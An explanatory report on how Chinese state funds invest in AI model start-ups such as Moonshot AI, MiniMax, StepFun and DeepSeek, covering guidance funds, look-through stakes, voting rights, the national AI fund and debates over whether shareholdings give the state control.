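# Chinese state investment in Moonshot AI, MiniMax, StepFun and other AI start-ups

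## How state money reaches a Chinese AI start-up

China's central and local governments own stakes in the country's independent AI model companies, but they seldom buy the shares directly. An investment fund usually buys them, often with money from another fund, so there can be several intermediaries between the public body that supplied the money and the company that spends it.

The five companies examined here all set out to train their own large AI models. Moonshot AI, in Beijing, makes the Kimi models. MiniMax, in Shanghai, builds models for text, speech and video, and its shares already trade in Hong Kong. StepFun, also in Shanghai, is the company of Jiang Daxin, a former Microsoft executive. Wang Xiaochuan, who earlier ran the search engine Sogou, founded Baichuan in 2023 and later turned it towards medicine. 01.AI, the company of former Google China head Kai-Fu Lee, took hundreds of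 millions of yuan from state-backed investors in Hangzhou, according to TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee’s 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment* (2026). DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese model developer, is not one of the five, but its two funding rounds of 2026 show unusually clearly how state money reaches a start-up.

### From a budget to a share register

State money usually reaches a Chinese AI start-up through a government guidance fund, an investment fund that a central or local government sets up to attract other money and steer it to chosen industries. *Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021) draws on hundreds of Chinese-language documents to describe how these funds operate. They are meant both to earn a return and to serve industrial policy.

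A government body, such as a city's finance bureau, starts the fund, announces a target size and pays for part of it out of the budget. It seeks the rest, most often 70 to 80% of the total, from other investors. Much of this outside money, which officials call "social capital", comes from state-owned companies and state banks, though many commentators take the phrase to mean private capital. To attract investors, the sponsoring government may give up some of its return or agree to bear their losses.

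The fund is commonly a limited partnership, the standard legal form in private equity. The limited partners supply money and take the gains or losses. The general partner manages the fund, chooses its investments and votes its shares. The general partner may be an arm of the government, a state-owned investment company or an outside professional firm, and which of these it is matters a good deal to any argument about state control. Luong and colleagues write that officials and government-appointed review committees also influence decisions, to a degree that varies by fund.

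Some guidance funds buy stakes in companies directly. Others act as a fund of funds, putting money into sub-funds that each have their own general partner, additional investors and conditions. These conditions often include a reinvestment requirement, which obliges the recipient to bring business to the locality that provided the money. On this route, money passes from a finance bureau or state company to a fund of funds, then to a sub-fund, and then to the start-up. Luong and colleagues quote an adviser to large guidance funds who said governments use this route because they lack the people and mechanisms to screen projects, so they hire someone who has them.

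*一周产业基金｜银行系AIC加码早期投资；沈阳发布10亿元AI基金* (姚, 2026), a weekly round-up, describes two ordinary cases. In Hunan province, a provincial guidance fund joined city funds and a listed manufacturer to create a sub-fund for weighing and measuring instruments. A separate management company runs the sub-fund, which raised 789 million yuan of its 1-billion-yuan target in its first close. In the port city of Xiamen, a district's investment fund took part indirectly in a new 2-billion-yuan industrial fund. The district fund owns part of a larger Xiamen manufacturing fund, which signed on to the new one.

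### State money that does not come from guidance funds

Guidance funds are only one kind of state-linked investor, meaning any investor controlled by a government body, state-owned company or state financial institution. State insurers, telephone companies, brokerages and the national social security fund also buy into AI companies, for reasons ranging from a customer relationship to financial returns. In July 2026 an investment vehicle of the social security fund appeared among Moonshot's shareholders in the company register, as 鞭牛士's *多只国资基金等入股月之暗面* (2026) reported.

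Counts of "state ownership" often combine different kinds of state investor, and DeepSeek's second round shows how much this can matter. 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*, puts the round at 105.5 billion yuan and the state's share at about 27%, or roughly 28 billion yuan, up from 2% in the first round. The government's dedicated AI fund put in 1 billion yuan both times, so it does not account for the increase. Much of the other state money in the second round came from investors such as China Mobile, China Telecom, the insurer China Life and the brokerage CITIC Securities.

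### What a stake is worth in money and in votes

Analysts usually measure a government's ownership of a start-up by its look-through stake, which they calculate by multiplying the percentages held at each layer of ownership. Suppose a city holds 40% of Fund A, Fund A holds 30% of Fund B, and Fund B holds 10% of a start-up. The city's look-through stake is 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.012, or 1.2%.

The 1.2% figure measures the city's share of the gains and losses, but it is a poor guide to influence because the general partner of Fund B votes the whole 10%. The city controls that vote if one of its companies is the general partner, but has no vote at the start-up if a private firm is. The state as a whole may own more than 1.2%, since the other investors in both funds may be state companies too. One researcher might record 1.2% for this structure, while another, who counts the full holding of any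 fund with public money in it, would record 10%.

The indirect stakes that investors hold through pooled vehicles are often tiny. After DeepSeek's first round, a partnership that pooled outside investors held 8.52% of the company. 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026) gives the indirect stakes of two listed companies that invested through such vehicles: 0.0114% for the luggage maker Korrun and 0.04% for the vitamin maker By-Health. State investors can also end up with less voting power than their share of the money would suggest. In the second round, China Mobile, China Telecom and a fund linked to China Life became partners in a similar vehicle. 杨 (2026) found in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* that its managing partner is a company in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, holds 99%.

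Under weighted voting rights, some shares, typically those of founders or executives, carry more votes than others, so an investor's share of the equity can differ from its share of the votes. One example is the video-generation company Kling, a subsidiary of the short-video platform Kuaishou. Kuaishou's *Updates to the Discloseable Transactions and Connected Transactions* (2026), a filing to the Hong Kong stock exchange, gives the executive Gai Kun's holding as 3.00% of Kling's equity and 23.62% of its votes once all the new shares and staff awards are in place. That works out at ten votes for each of his shares. Every other shareholder's portion of the votes will be about a fifth smaller than its portion of the equity.

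In a red-chip structure, a holding company registered abroad, often in the Cayman Islands, owns or controls a business in mainland China. Where Chinese law limits foreign ownership, the holding company may control the business through contracts instead of shares. The structure lets foreign funds invest dollars and makes it easier to list outside the mainland. Some investors hold shares in the foreign parent and others in the mainland company, but the mainland register lists only the latter. Kuaishou, for example, is a Cayman company, but the investors in Kling bought shares of its Beijing subsidiary.

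### Why the state's share grew

Foreign investors once funded much of China's technology industry. Wang reports in *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* that deals with a foreign investor fell from 54.8% of Chinese venture capital by value in 2018 to roughly 20% in 2023. Funds that raise dollars fell from nearly 14% of venture fundraising for China in 2021 to barely 1% by early 2025. Tension between the American and Chinese governments caused most of this decline. In August 2023 President Biden ordered restrictions on American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. By the time the order took effect in January 2025, many firms had already split off their Chinese arms, shrunk them or left China.

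Private Chinese investors could not fill the gap. In 2018, asset-management rules restricted the wealth-management products that had been the largest domestic source of private funding. In 2021, regulators fined Alibaba a record 18.2 billion yuan and opened an investigation of the ride-hailing company DiDi around the time of its New York listing, while American auditing law put Chinese companies at risk of removal from US exchanges. This left investors with fewer ways to sell their stakes. By 2024, venture fundraising had fallen to its lowest level in almost a decade, and state-owned capital supplied 82% of that year's new money from limited partners, according to Wang's figures.

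*How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) cites data from the provider Zerone showing that state-affiliated investors provided just under 79% of committed capital in China's private-equity market in 2021 and more than 90% in 2025. The state was already dominant two years before Biden's order, so the foreign retreat can explain only part of its position. The state's share can also rise when other investors leave, even if the state commits no more money than before.

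Since then private money has partly come back. Dollar funds that specialise in China have raised capital more actively since 2025, according to 凤凰网's *月之暗面“金主”再募5亿美元，重仓中国AI* (2026), which reports that Monolith Management, an early backer of Moonshot, was seeking about $500 million for a new AI fund. Total investment in Chinese AI passed 300 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025, according to Yicai Global's *China’s AI Funding Exceeds 2025 Total in First Half* (2026). Zerone's 90% state share also describes the money that goes into funds, and large technology companies can invest without one, so AI start-ups can be mostly in private hands even when the fund market is not. Across DeepSeek's two rounds, technology companies supplied about 42% of the money and state investors about 19%, according to figures relayed by 智东西.

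Large totals for state funds can include money that has not arrived. Investors promise a sum, known as committed capital, and the fund manager normally calls for it over several years. Some of it never comes. The money that has arrived is known as paid-in capital. The figure most often quoted for guidance funds, 7.7 trillion yuan up to the end of 2024, is committed capital. Wang notes that it also includes infrastructure partnerships, and that without them the sum is 6.44 trillion, against targets of 10.39 trillion. Luong and colleagues reported a wider gap for early 2020, with targets of 11 trillion yuan and 4.76 trillion raised. Single funds can fall just as far short. The China Internet Investment Fund, which the Finance Ministry and the internet regulator launched in 2017, planned for 100 billion yuan. It has 30.1 billion paid in, according to *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026) by 战投观察,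 a trade account that follows state investors.

### The national AI fund

On 17 January 2025, days after the United States tightened its controls on chip exports, China's central government registered a fund solely for AI, the National AI Industry Investment Fund. It has a registered size of 60.06 billion yuan, about $8.2 billion at the time, and a 13-year term. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the Ministry of Finance back it. Its stated scope is the whole AI supply chain, from computing power and data to applications, with particular attention to robots and self-driving vehicles. According to Wang, it explicitly targets early-stage ventures.

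According to a Kuaishou filing, 99.90% of the national AI fund belongs to the third phase of the state chip fund, the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, whose largest shareholder is the Finance Ministry. That third phase began in 2024 with 344 billion yuan, so the government committed about a sixth of a semiconductor fund to AI. The national AI fund is an unusual guidance fund because its ministries did not have to find outside limited partners, and if it draws in other money at all, it does so when private investors join the same funding rounds.

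The general partner, Guozhi Investment, holds the remaining 0.10%. Guozhi invests money from a national fund and votes the resulting shares, but its ultimate controller is the Shanghai government's state-asset regulator. The regulator's own look-through stake in anything the fund buys is close to zero.

Only some of the fund's investments are public. On 19 October 2026 Wei Wei, an official of the industry ministry, told a press conference that the fund had backed a number of high-quality projects. *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026), from the business news service Caixin (财新网), lists three direct investments that were public by then: DeepSeek, Moonshot and Kling. The second payment to DeepSeek was reported ten days later. 证券时报's *月之暗面35亿美元融资背后* puts Moonshot's F round at $3.5 billion, but how much the fund put into it is not public. 界面's *新石器完成近4亿美元融资，国家人工智能产业投资基金领投* (2026), citing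 people in the investment industry, reports that the fund also invested in the delivery-vehicle maker Neolix.

| Company | Amount from the national AI fund | Stake | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, first round | about 980 million yuan | 0.28% | 财新网; 证券时报 |
| DeepSeek, second round | 1 billion yuan | not public | 智东西 |
| Moonshot AI, F round | not public | not public | 财新网 |
| Kling | 1.4 billion yuan | 1.14% of equity, 0.90% of votes | Kuaishou |
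| Neolix, round of nearly $400 million | not public | not public | 界面 |

The known amounts total about 3.4 billion yuan, less than 6% of the fund's registered size. 战投观察, a trade account, searched company registers and press reports and listed about 16 investments worth 5.4 billion yuan, including small holdings in the speech-recognition company iFlytek, the security firm Chaitin and the robot maker Deep Robotics. Its list is weaker evidence than a stock-exchange filing, but even by its count the fund had invested less than a tenth of its money in 21 months. The biggest known purchases also do not fit well with the early-stage target. DeepSeek was worth 350 billion yuan after its first round and Moonshot $35 billion after its F round, by 财新网's figures, and neither had trouble finding other investors.

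Less than a year after the AI fund, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, and the Finance Ministry launched a separate, larger fund with a similar name. This 100-billion-yuan national venture capital guidance fund covers chips, quantum technology and biomedicine as well as AI. It closely follows the layered model. A national company puts money into three regional funds, around Beijing, the Yangtze delta and the Greater Bay Area in the south, and these fund sub-funds that private venture firms typically run.

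## What state investors hold in each company

MiniMax is the only one of the five companies to have listed its shares, and the only one to have published a full list of its shareholders and their votes. An outside firm has reconstructed part of Moonshot's ownership from mainland records. StepFun, Baichuan and 01.AI have taken state money, but the sizes of the resulting stakes are not public.

### MiniMax

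MiniMax's shares began trading in Hong Kong on 9 January 2026, according to *Built and Owned* (2026), a report by WireScreen, a firm that traces ownership through Chinese corporate filings. MiniMax's December 2025 listing document shows who held shares in the group's parent, a Cayman Islands company, at the time.

Some of MiniMax's shareholders are plainly state-linked. Two funds controlled by China Life, the state insurer, held 1.13% of the shares. The fund SSCI Leading AI held 0.32%. SSCI stands for Shanghai State-owned Capital Investment, an investment company of the Shanghai government. A media fund of the state broadcaster held another 0.32%. Together these funds held 4.94 million of MiniMax's 280.06 million shares, or about 1.8%.

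The state-linked funds held 1.8% of MiniMax's shares but 0.47% of the votes, because the company has weighted voting rights. The founders' 85.8 million shares carried ten votes each, and the other 194.3 million shares, including the funds' 4.94 million, carried one vote each, for a total of about 1,052 million votes. Yan Junjie, the founder who chairs the company, controlled about 28% of the shares and 75% of the votes. On a few kinds of resolution every share has one vote, so the funds would have had 1.8% of the votes.

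| Holder in December 2025 | Shares | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Yan Junjie's holding companies | 28.2% | 74.9% |
| Alibaba | 13.66% | 3.64% |
| China Life funds | 1.13% | 0.30% |
| SSCI Leading AI | 0.32% | 0.08% |
| State broadcaster's fund | 0.32% | 0.08% |
| Two CICC funds | 0.37% | 0.10% |
| Guangqi fund | 0.46% | 0.12% |
| Forterra fund and an affiliate | 0.45% | 0.12% |
| Guofang fund | 0.14% | 0.04% |

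The last four rows are harder to classify. Subsidiaries of the investment bank CICC manage the two CICC funds, and CICC's largest shareholder is Central Huijin, an investment company of the central government. Counting the two funds brings the state-linked total to 2.1% of the shares. The Guangqi, Forterra and Guofang funds are Shanghai partnerships, but their controllers are not listed in the register. If all of them are state-linked, the total is about 3.2% of the shares and 0.85% of the votes. The register also shows 0.47% for the China Orient Enhanced Income Fund, which shares its name with a state-owned manager of bad debts. Adding that fund would still keep the state-linked share of votes just under 1%.

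These percentages count the entire holding of each fund that a state body appears to manage, not just the state's share of it. Private funds may also hold public money. For example, the investment firm Hillhouse controls a vehicle that owns 1.23% of MiniMax and gets its money from five other funds, whose investors the register does not list.

State-linked funds also supplied little of MiniMax's money. The company raised about $1.56 billion in seven rounds between 2021 and August 2025. Even at the last round's price of $15.14 a share, the highest of the seven, the 4.94 million shares of the clearly state-linked funds would have cost about $75 million, less than 5% of the total.

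Before MiniMax listed, a small investor could have had more influence than its votes suggest. The company had granted its early investors special rights, including rights to information, to appoint directors and to redeem their shares. Redemption rights let an investor make a company, or sometimes its founder, buy back the investor's shares if the company misses a target such as a listing date. The document describes the special rights for the investors as a group and doesn't specify which ones the state funds held. Under a shareholders' agreement of June 2025, the redemption rights were suspended just before MiniMax first applied to list, and all the special rights ended on listing. The state funds have since had the ordinary rights of a small shareholder.

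The register is now almost a year old. MiniMax sold new shares at the listing and again in July 2026, when it raised HK$16 billion from a share placement and convertible bonds. WireScreen puts Yan's voting power at 72.1% at the listing and his shareholding at 22.7% after the July sale. The state funds' percentages will have fallen too, unless the funds bought more shares. The funds could also have sold all their shares without disclosing it publicly, because Hong Kong only requires shareholders with 5% or more to report their dealings.

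The Beijing developer Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, grew out of Tsinghua University and listed in Hong Kong one day before MiniMax. Government bodies hold 4.9% of Zhipu and the university, itself a state institution, holds 3.5%, according to WireScreen's figures from the Zhipu prospectus. A group of eight shareholders who act together holds 30.2%. Zhipu therefore has more state ownership than MiniMax, even on the widest count of state funds in MiniMax, but the state holds far less than the founders in both companies.

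### Moonshot AI

The best evidence on Moonshot is WireScreen's tracing of the ownership of its mainland company, Beijing Moonshot AI, on 6 August 2026. The company had thirteen direct shareholders, none of them a government body. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, held 51.8%, a growth fund held 11.8%, a technology-innovation fund held 4.0%, and Tencent held shares through an investment vehicle. WireScreen then traced each fund and partnership back to its own investors and found eighteen government bodies with a combined indirect stake of 18.1%.

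The National Council for Social Security Fund, which manages the national pension reserve, accounts for 7.4 points of the state's 18.1%, or about two-fifths. Shenzhen's finance bureau has 2.7%, the central government's state-asset regulator 1.3%, the city of Yangzhou 1% and Shanghai's state-asset regulator 0.8%. The other thirteen bodies share the remaining 4.9 points, and none has more than 0.6%. The 18.1% measures economic interest, and WireScreen does not give the voting power that the state controls through these funds.

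Much of this holding is probably recent. In July 2026, the social security fund's vehicle and a Shenzhen growth fund became shareholders, and the company's registered capital rose from 1 million yuan to about 1.524 million, 鞭牛士 reported. The new capital made up about 34% of the new total. If Yang bought none of it, his 51.8% stake in August would have been about 79% before the increase.

WireScreen's total also depends on which investors count as government bodies. It records a further 4.5% for state enterprises, 3.6% for guidance funds and 1.8% for state-linked insurers, and does not add the first two to the 18.1% or to each other. Adding them could count some shares twice, since a finance bureau may own part of a guidance fund. If none of the holdings overlapped, the four groups would hold 28% in total.

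A more serious limit is that WireScreen traced the ownership of only Moonshot's Beijing company. Moonshot still had a red-chip structure at the time, so the figures leave out anyone who held shares in the offshore parent. Press reports have put Alibaba's stake in Moonshot anywhere from the mid-teens to 36%, and Moonshot has confirmed none of these figures. A 36% stake could not be in the Beijing company, because Yang and the government bodies together account for 69.9% of it.

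For this reason, 18.1% of the Beijing company should not be read as 18.1% of Moonshot. The amounts raised also suggest that the state does not own 18.1% of the whole group. At Moonshot's $35 billion valuation after its F round in July, that stake would be worth $6.3 billion, but the May and July rounds together raised only about $5.5 billion, much of it from private investors. The state could still have reached 18.1% by buying heavily at earlier, lower prices, but the July change to the register makes this unlikely. State investors may also hold shares in Moonshot's overseas parent, as they do in MiniMax's. A search of MiniMax's mainland registers would have missed those investors, because its Cayman parent wholly owns the main operating companies.

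Reports on Moonshot's funding rounds name a few other state investors. China Mobile joined the round of more than $2 billion in May 2026, alongside the delivery company Meituan and the private-equity firm CPE, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). The national AI fund took part in the F round. In August, 杨's *消息称月之暗面将完成Pre-IPO融资，正调整公司架构* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Moonshot was bringing in several more large state-backed investors while it reorganised, in the hope of winning regulators' approval for a listing. How much each investor bought is not public, and WireScreen's figures may already include some of these purchases.

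Moonshot filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing at the start of September 2026. China Money Network reports a $3 billion target for the listing and a $50 billion valuation in the company's latest funding round. A week later, *Chinese AI startup Moonshot reportedly eyes Hong Kong, Shanghai dual-listing* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that Moonshot was also considering a Shanghai listing, partly because of the queue of companies to list in Hong Kong.

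Accounts differ on whether Moonshot has finished dismantling its red-chip structure. Osawa's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* describes the overhaul as complete. DoNews' *月之暗面拟赴港沪两地上市，估值约500亿美元*, an automatically generated news brief from 10 September, describes it as incomplete and gives early 2027 as the earliest date for trading. Once the overseas investors have moved their holdings into the mainland company, its shareholder register will cover the whole group, and the state's percentage there may fall sharply. If those investors received half of the enlarged company, the state's share would fall from 18.1% to about 9%. A public prospectus would settle the matter, but a confidential filing does not give outsiders a new list of shareholders.

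### StepFun

StepFun has had state investors in each of its last three funding rounds. Shanghai State-owned Capital Investment, the city-owned company behind one of MiniMax's shareholders, joined the December 2024 round, which raised several hundred million dollars. Tencent and the venture firms 5Y Capital and Qiming also took part, according to 智东西's *曝阶跃星辰或周一启动港股IPO！估值破800亿元* (2026).

The January 2026 round raised more than 5 billion yuan. 智东西 lists Xiamen ITG, a trading group that the city of Xiamen controls, among the main investors. WireScreen adds China Life, Pudong Venture Capital and other Shanghai state investment vehicles. The private investors included Tencent, 5Y Capital and the electronics manufacturer Huaqin.

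In May 2026 StepFun raised nearly $2.5 billion more. 凤凰网科技's *阶跃星辰被曝最快今日提交港股IPO申请，估值最高120亿美元* (2026) lists mostly hardware companies among the investors, such as Huaqin, the phone maker Longcheer and the telecoms-equipment maker ZTE. They fit StepFun's strategy of building its models into phones and cars. The article also lists the Hong Kong Investment Corporation, which the Hong Kong government owns. StepFun was the first developer of general-purpose models that the corporation invested in directly, according to 鉅亨網, a Taiwanese financial news site.

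None of these accounts gives an amount or a percentage for any state investor. The last version of the mainland register that WireScreen obtained doesn't provide these figures either. It shows a 99% holding and predates April 2026, when StepFun became a joint-stock company and dismantled its red-chip structure. By then StepFun had already closed two rounds with state investors, so their interests must have been held elsewhere, most likely in the overseas parent. Without the later register, any estimate of the state's share would be guesswork. The company's two rounds of 2026 raised more than 20 billion yuan in total, but it is unknown how much of that came from the state.

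A prospectus would supply the missing figures, and in June StepFun was reportedly about to apply for a Hong Kong listing at a valuation of up to $12 billion. On 4 December 2026, however, 鉅亨網 relayed a Reuters report that StepFun had suspended its plans after the fall of Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai, in an anti-corruption investigation. Regulators are reportedly widening their review of the technology investments that Chen supported. The chip-software company Infinigence has also suspended its listing.

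### Baichuan and 01.AI

Baichuan announced in July 2024 that it had raised 5 billion yuan, with Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi among the investors. It also named investors linked to three city governments: the AI industry funds of Beijing and Shanghai, and Shenzhen Capital Group, a venture investor that the Shenzhen government controls. Baichuan did not disclose in the announcement how much any of these investors paid or what percentage of the company they received.

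The documented state money in 01.AI is the Hangzhou investment. Calculating the percentage stake it represents would require the company's valuation at the time. In either company, an investor's special rights could matter more than the size of its stake.

In June, 郭 (2026) reported in *阶跃星辰冲刺港股，起底第三股的底牌与悬念* that both companies had since dropped out of the competition to build general-purpose models. Neither had listed by then, and StepFun was still hoping to become the third Chinese developer of large models on the Hong Kong exchange, after Zhipu and MiniMax.

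## The case that state money brings control

American critics who say that the Chinese state controls the country's AI companies rarely base the claim on share ownership. In March 2025 OpenAI told the White House science office that DeepSeek was "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled", and that the Communist Party could compel it to manipulate its models to cause harm. A month later, in *DeepSeek Unmasked*, the House of Representatives' select committee on the Chinese Communist Party accused DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to China and slanting its answers towards Party positions, as Chinese law requires. DeepSeek had no known state shareholder at the time. It first raised outside money in June 2026, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026).

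American restriction lists do not follow share ownership closely. WireScreen studied Zhipu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, StepFun and MiniMax, and only Zhipu was on such a list in February 2025. The Commerce Department said it listed Zhipu because the company's research helped to modernise China's military.

The argument that shareholdings give the state control comes mainly from political scientists. In *The Rise of the Investor State* (2020), Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire describe a Chinese state that increasingly acts through minority stakes in firms. In *Party-State Capitalism in China* (2021), Margaret Pearson, Rithmire and Kellee Tsai group these stakes with Party cells inside private firms and politicised dealings with foreign companies. They argue that the Party now often puts its political security before growth, and that the line between state and private business has blurred. On this view, a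 shareholding matters because it lets the state learn of a company's plans early and object to them without issuing a public order.

### How a small stake could bring influence

An investor's formal power depends on its contract as well as the size of its stake. A shareholders' agreement can give the holder of 1% a board seat, or a veto over decisions such as issuing new shares, selling the company or changing its business. MiniMax's early investors had such rights until the company listed. The agreements at Moonshot, StepFun, Baichuan and 01.AI are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether their state investors have a veto.

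The clearest cases of small stakes with large rights come from internet companies. A special management share, often called a golden share, is a small state stake, typically 1%, that carries rights such as a board seat or a veto. In April 2021 a company part-owned by the China Internet Investment Fund, which the internet regulator helped to launch, took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and one of its three board seats. The Financial Times reported in January 2023 that an arm of the same fund had taken 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary in Guangzhou, which also gained a new director. ByteDance's video app TikTok has said that the purpose of the ByteDance stake was to obtain a Chinese news licence and that it does not affect business abroad.

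These cases show that the state can get a board seat for a trivial sum when it wants one. They are weaker evidence about AI start-ups, because both subsidiaries ran media platforms, and the state has long taken an interest in media content. But chatbots also produce content for the public, so the same reasoning could extend to AI companies. No special management share has been publicly reported in any of the five AI companies.

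Redemption rights, by contrast, give an investor a claim to money, usually its original payment plus interest. If the contract also makes the founder liable, a founder who cannot pay may lose personal assets and be put on a court blacklist that bars debtors from flights and high-speed trains. One Shanghai law firm estimated that more than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals included redemption rights, the Financial Times reported in 2024. Shenzhen Capital Group, one of Baichuan's investors, has gone to court to enforce such rights against other companies.

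Private investors use the same clauses, but state investors have an extra reason to enforce them, because officials can face blame for losing public money. The threat of enforcement is greatest when a company is short of cash or its listing is delayed. MiniMax no longer faces this threat, because its investors' redemption rights ended when it listed. StepFun has reportedly suspended its listing plans, which would give its investors more leverage if they hold redemption rights tied to a listing date. It is not public whether they do.

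A founder may also defer to the state in the hope of getting more money later. State-affiliated investors now supply more than 90% of the capital committed to China's private-equity funds, so a company that offends one of them may worry about losing support from the others. This pressure should be weakest at companies that investors are competing to fund, of which DeepSeek is the best-documented example.

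### DeepSeek's voting terms

In DeepSeek's first round, which closed in June 2026, commercial investors reportedly had to invest through a partnership controlled by founder Liang Wenfeng. They gave up their votes and agreed not to sell for five years unless the company listed sooner, according to 智东西. The national AI fund instead bought its shares directly, and WireScreen describes its stake as the only outside holding with a vote.

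*DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) reports that the fund paid about 980 million yuan, which at a valuation of 350 billion yuan buys the 0.28% stake listed in the company register. Jiang gives a higher valuation of about 400 billion, at which the same payment would have bought only 0.245%. The rest of the round also supports the lower valuation. At 350 billion, the 8.52% that the investors' partnership received is worth about 29.8 billion yuan. Adding the fund's payment gives just under 31 billion, which is about what remains of the roughly 51-billion-yuan round after subtracting Liang's own 20 billion.

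Under China's Company Law, shareholders in a limited liability company such as DeepSeek vote in proportion to their registered capital, unless the company's articles provide otherwise. Major changes, such as a merger or a capital increase, need two-thirds of the votes. A holder of 0.28% therefore cannot block anything, and it is far below the 10% needed to call a special meeting. But it has the right to read the minutes of shareholder meetings, the board's resolutions and the financial reports, ask to inspect the accounts, and challenge an improperly passed resolution in court.

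Access to information may be worth more to the state than voting rights. 杨 reported that investors in the second round received little material about DeepSeek, and that those who asked for better terms were mostly told they could not negotiate. A separate agreement could give the national AI fund further rights, such as a veto, but nobody has reported one.

Reports put the second round at 105.5 billion yuan. According to 郑, its investors also put their money into a partnership and have no vote. DeepSeek had not disclosed the amount or other details when the register changed in November, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). This account of the terms therefore relies on press reports and the register.

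The national AI fund invested another 1 billion yuan in DeepSeek, and the register suggests it again bought shares directly. DeepSeek's registered capital rose by 3,471,211 yuan. The partnership accounts for 3,438,974 yuan of the increase, according to 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026). The remaining 32,237 yuan is 0.16% of the enlarged company, worth about 1 billion yuan at the reported valuation of 615.5 billion. The fund is not among the partnership's 31 new partners, whose shares add up to 100% of the partnership. No published account reports a second direct purchase, but the figures closely match one. If the fund did buy directly again, it now holds about 0.39% of DeepSeek.

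| Holder after the second round | Share of DeepSeek | Who casts the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng, directly and indirectly | 67.42% | Liang |
| Second-round partnership | 17.27% | Liang's company |
| First-round partnership | about 7.0% | Liang's company |
| National AI fund | about 0.39%, if it bought directly again | The fund's manager |

State-linked companies such as China Mobile supplied about 26% of the second partnership's money. That gives them an economic interest of roughly 4.6% in DeepSeek, more than ten times the national AI fund's, but they have no vote. Liang's own stake is just over two-thirds. Assuming he controls the vehicles through which he holds it, he directs about 92% of the votes, including those of the two partnerships.

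The exception for the national AI fund is still the best evidence in this case for the control view. DeepSeek did not need the fund's money, which made up about 2% of the first round and 1% of the second, yet it gave the fund terms that Tencent could not get. The fund may have needed the exception because of its own rules. According to 杨, some state investors stayed out of the second round because their rules barred them from entering the partnership structure. But DeepSeek made an exception only for the central government's fund and not for those investors, which suggests that the fund's political standing played a part.

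Liang also limited what the state could gain. Jiang writes that the state chip fund, the parent of the national AI fund, was earlier speculated to be leading DeepSeek's first funding round, but that Liang became the largest backer instead. DeepSeek also vetted the investors behind the participating funds and turned at least one away.

### What fund managers fear

Investors' contracts show what rights they have, but not how recipients expect them to behave. Colonnelli, Li and Liu (2023), in *Investing with the Government*, measured those expectations among general partners, who manage the funds that invest in start-ups, rather than among the start-ups themselves.

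The researchers ran the experiment in 2019 with Zero2IPO, a Chinese firm that provides data and services to the investment industry. The survey covered 688 leading fund managers, who together accounted for nearly $1 trillion, and had a response rate of 43%. Each manager rated 20 profiles of hypothetical limited partners on how much they would like to work with the investor and how likely the investor was to want to work with them. The researchers randomly varied details such as the investor's headquarters, capital and government ties, which let them isolate the effect of those ties. The managers had a reason to answer honestly because Zero2IPO promised to use their ratings to introduce them to real investors.

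On average, fund managers preferred investors without government ties. This preference came entirely from private managers and was strongest among the best performers. Government-owned managers did not mind government money. The aversion was stronger among funds focused on new technology than among those in state-dominated industries.

In follow-up surveys, managers complained most about political interference in investment decisions, and less about uncertain policy and unprofessional staff. They also saw advantages in having a government partner. Chicago Booth, the business school where Colonnelli teaches, lists quicker regulatory approval, better information and useful connections among them.

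The managers most disliked central government agencies. They were neutral or even slightly favourable towards local governments, which Colonnelli and colleagues connect with the approvals and tax benefits that local officials can offer. Much of the documented state money in StepFun and 01.AI is local, from Shanghai, Xiamen and Hangzhou, so the experiment gives little reason to think that those founders took it reluctantly. DeepSeek's arrangement fits less well with the managers' preferences, since its only outside investor with a vote represents the central government.

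The experiment shows that experienced investors expected interference and would have paid something to avoid it. It did not measure actual interference, and it took place when private money was easier to find. It also concerned limited partners, who are legally supposed to leave investment decisions to the fund manager. A state fund that owns shares in a start-up is in a different position. Even so, the managers' fear is more than a foreign stereotype, because they deal with the state for a living and are well placed to judge how it behaves.

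Colonnelli and colleagues also found that, in the market's actual investments, government investors put a disproportionate share of their money into fund managers that the government partly owned. About a third of all managers had a government body as a minority owner. This bears on who votes the shares, because state money is more likely than other money to reach a manager with state ties of its own.

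### Control without shares

In *Beyond Ownership* (2015), the legal scholars Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng argue that ownership is a poor guide to a Chinese company's independence. They write that the state often has less control over state-owned companies, and more over private ones, than its shareholdings suggest. Large firms of both kinds depend on official favour for licences, finance and market position. Officials can summon executives for a reprimand or exert influence through industry associations. Milhaupt and Zheng found that at 95 of the 100 largest private firms, the founder or controlling owner was serving or had served in a Party or state body, such as a legislature or political advisory conference.

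If they are right, a company with a state shareholder may obey the state for other reasons. There is plenty of evidence for this in the AI industry. Since August 2023, China's rules for generative AI have required services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values", and services able to influence public opinion must pass a security assessment. The rules apply to all providers, whoever owns them. Regulators also didn't need a seat on Alibaba's board to impose a record fine on the company in 2021.

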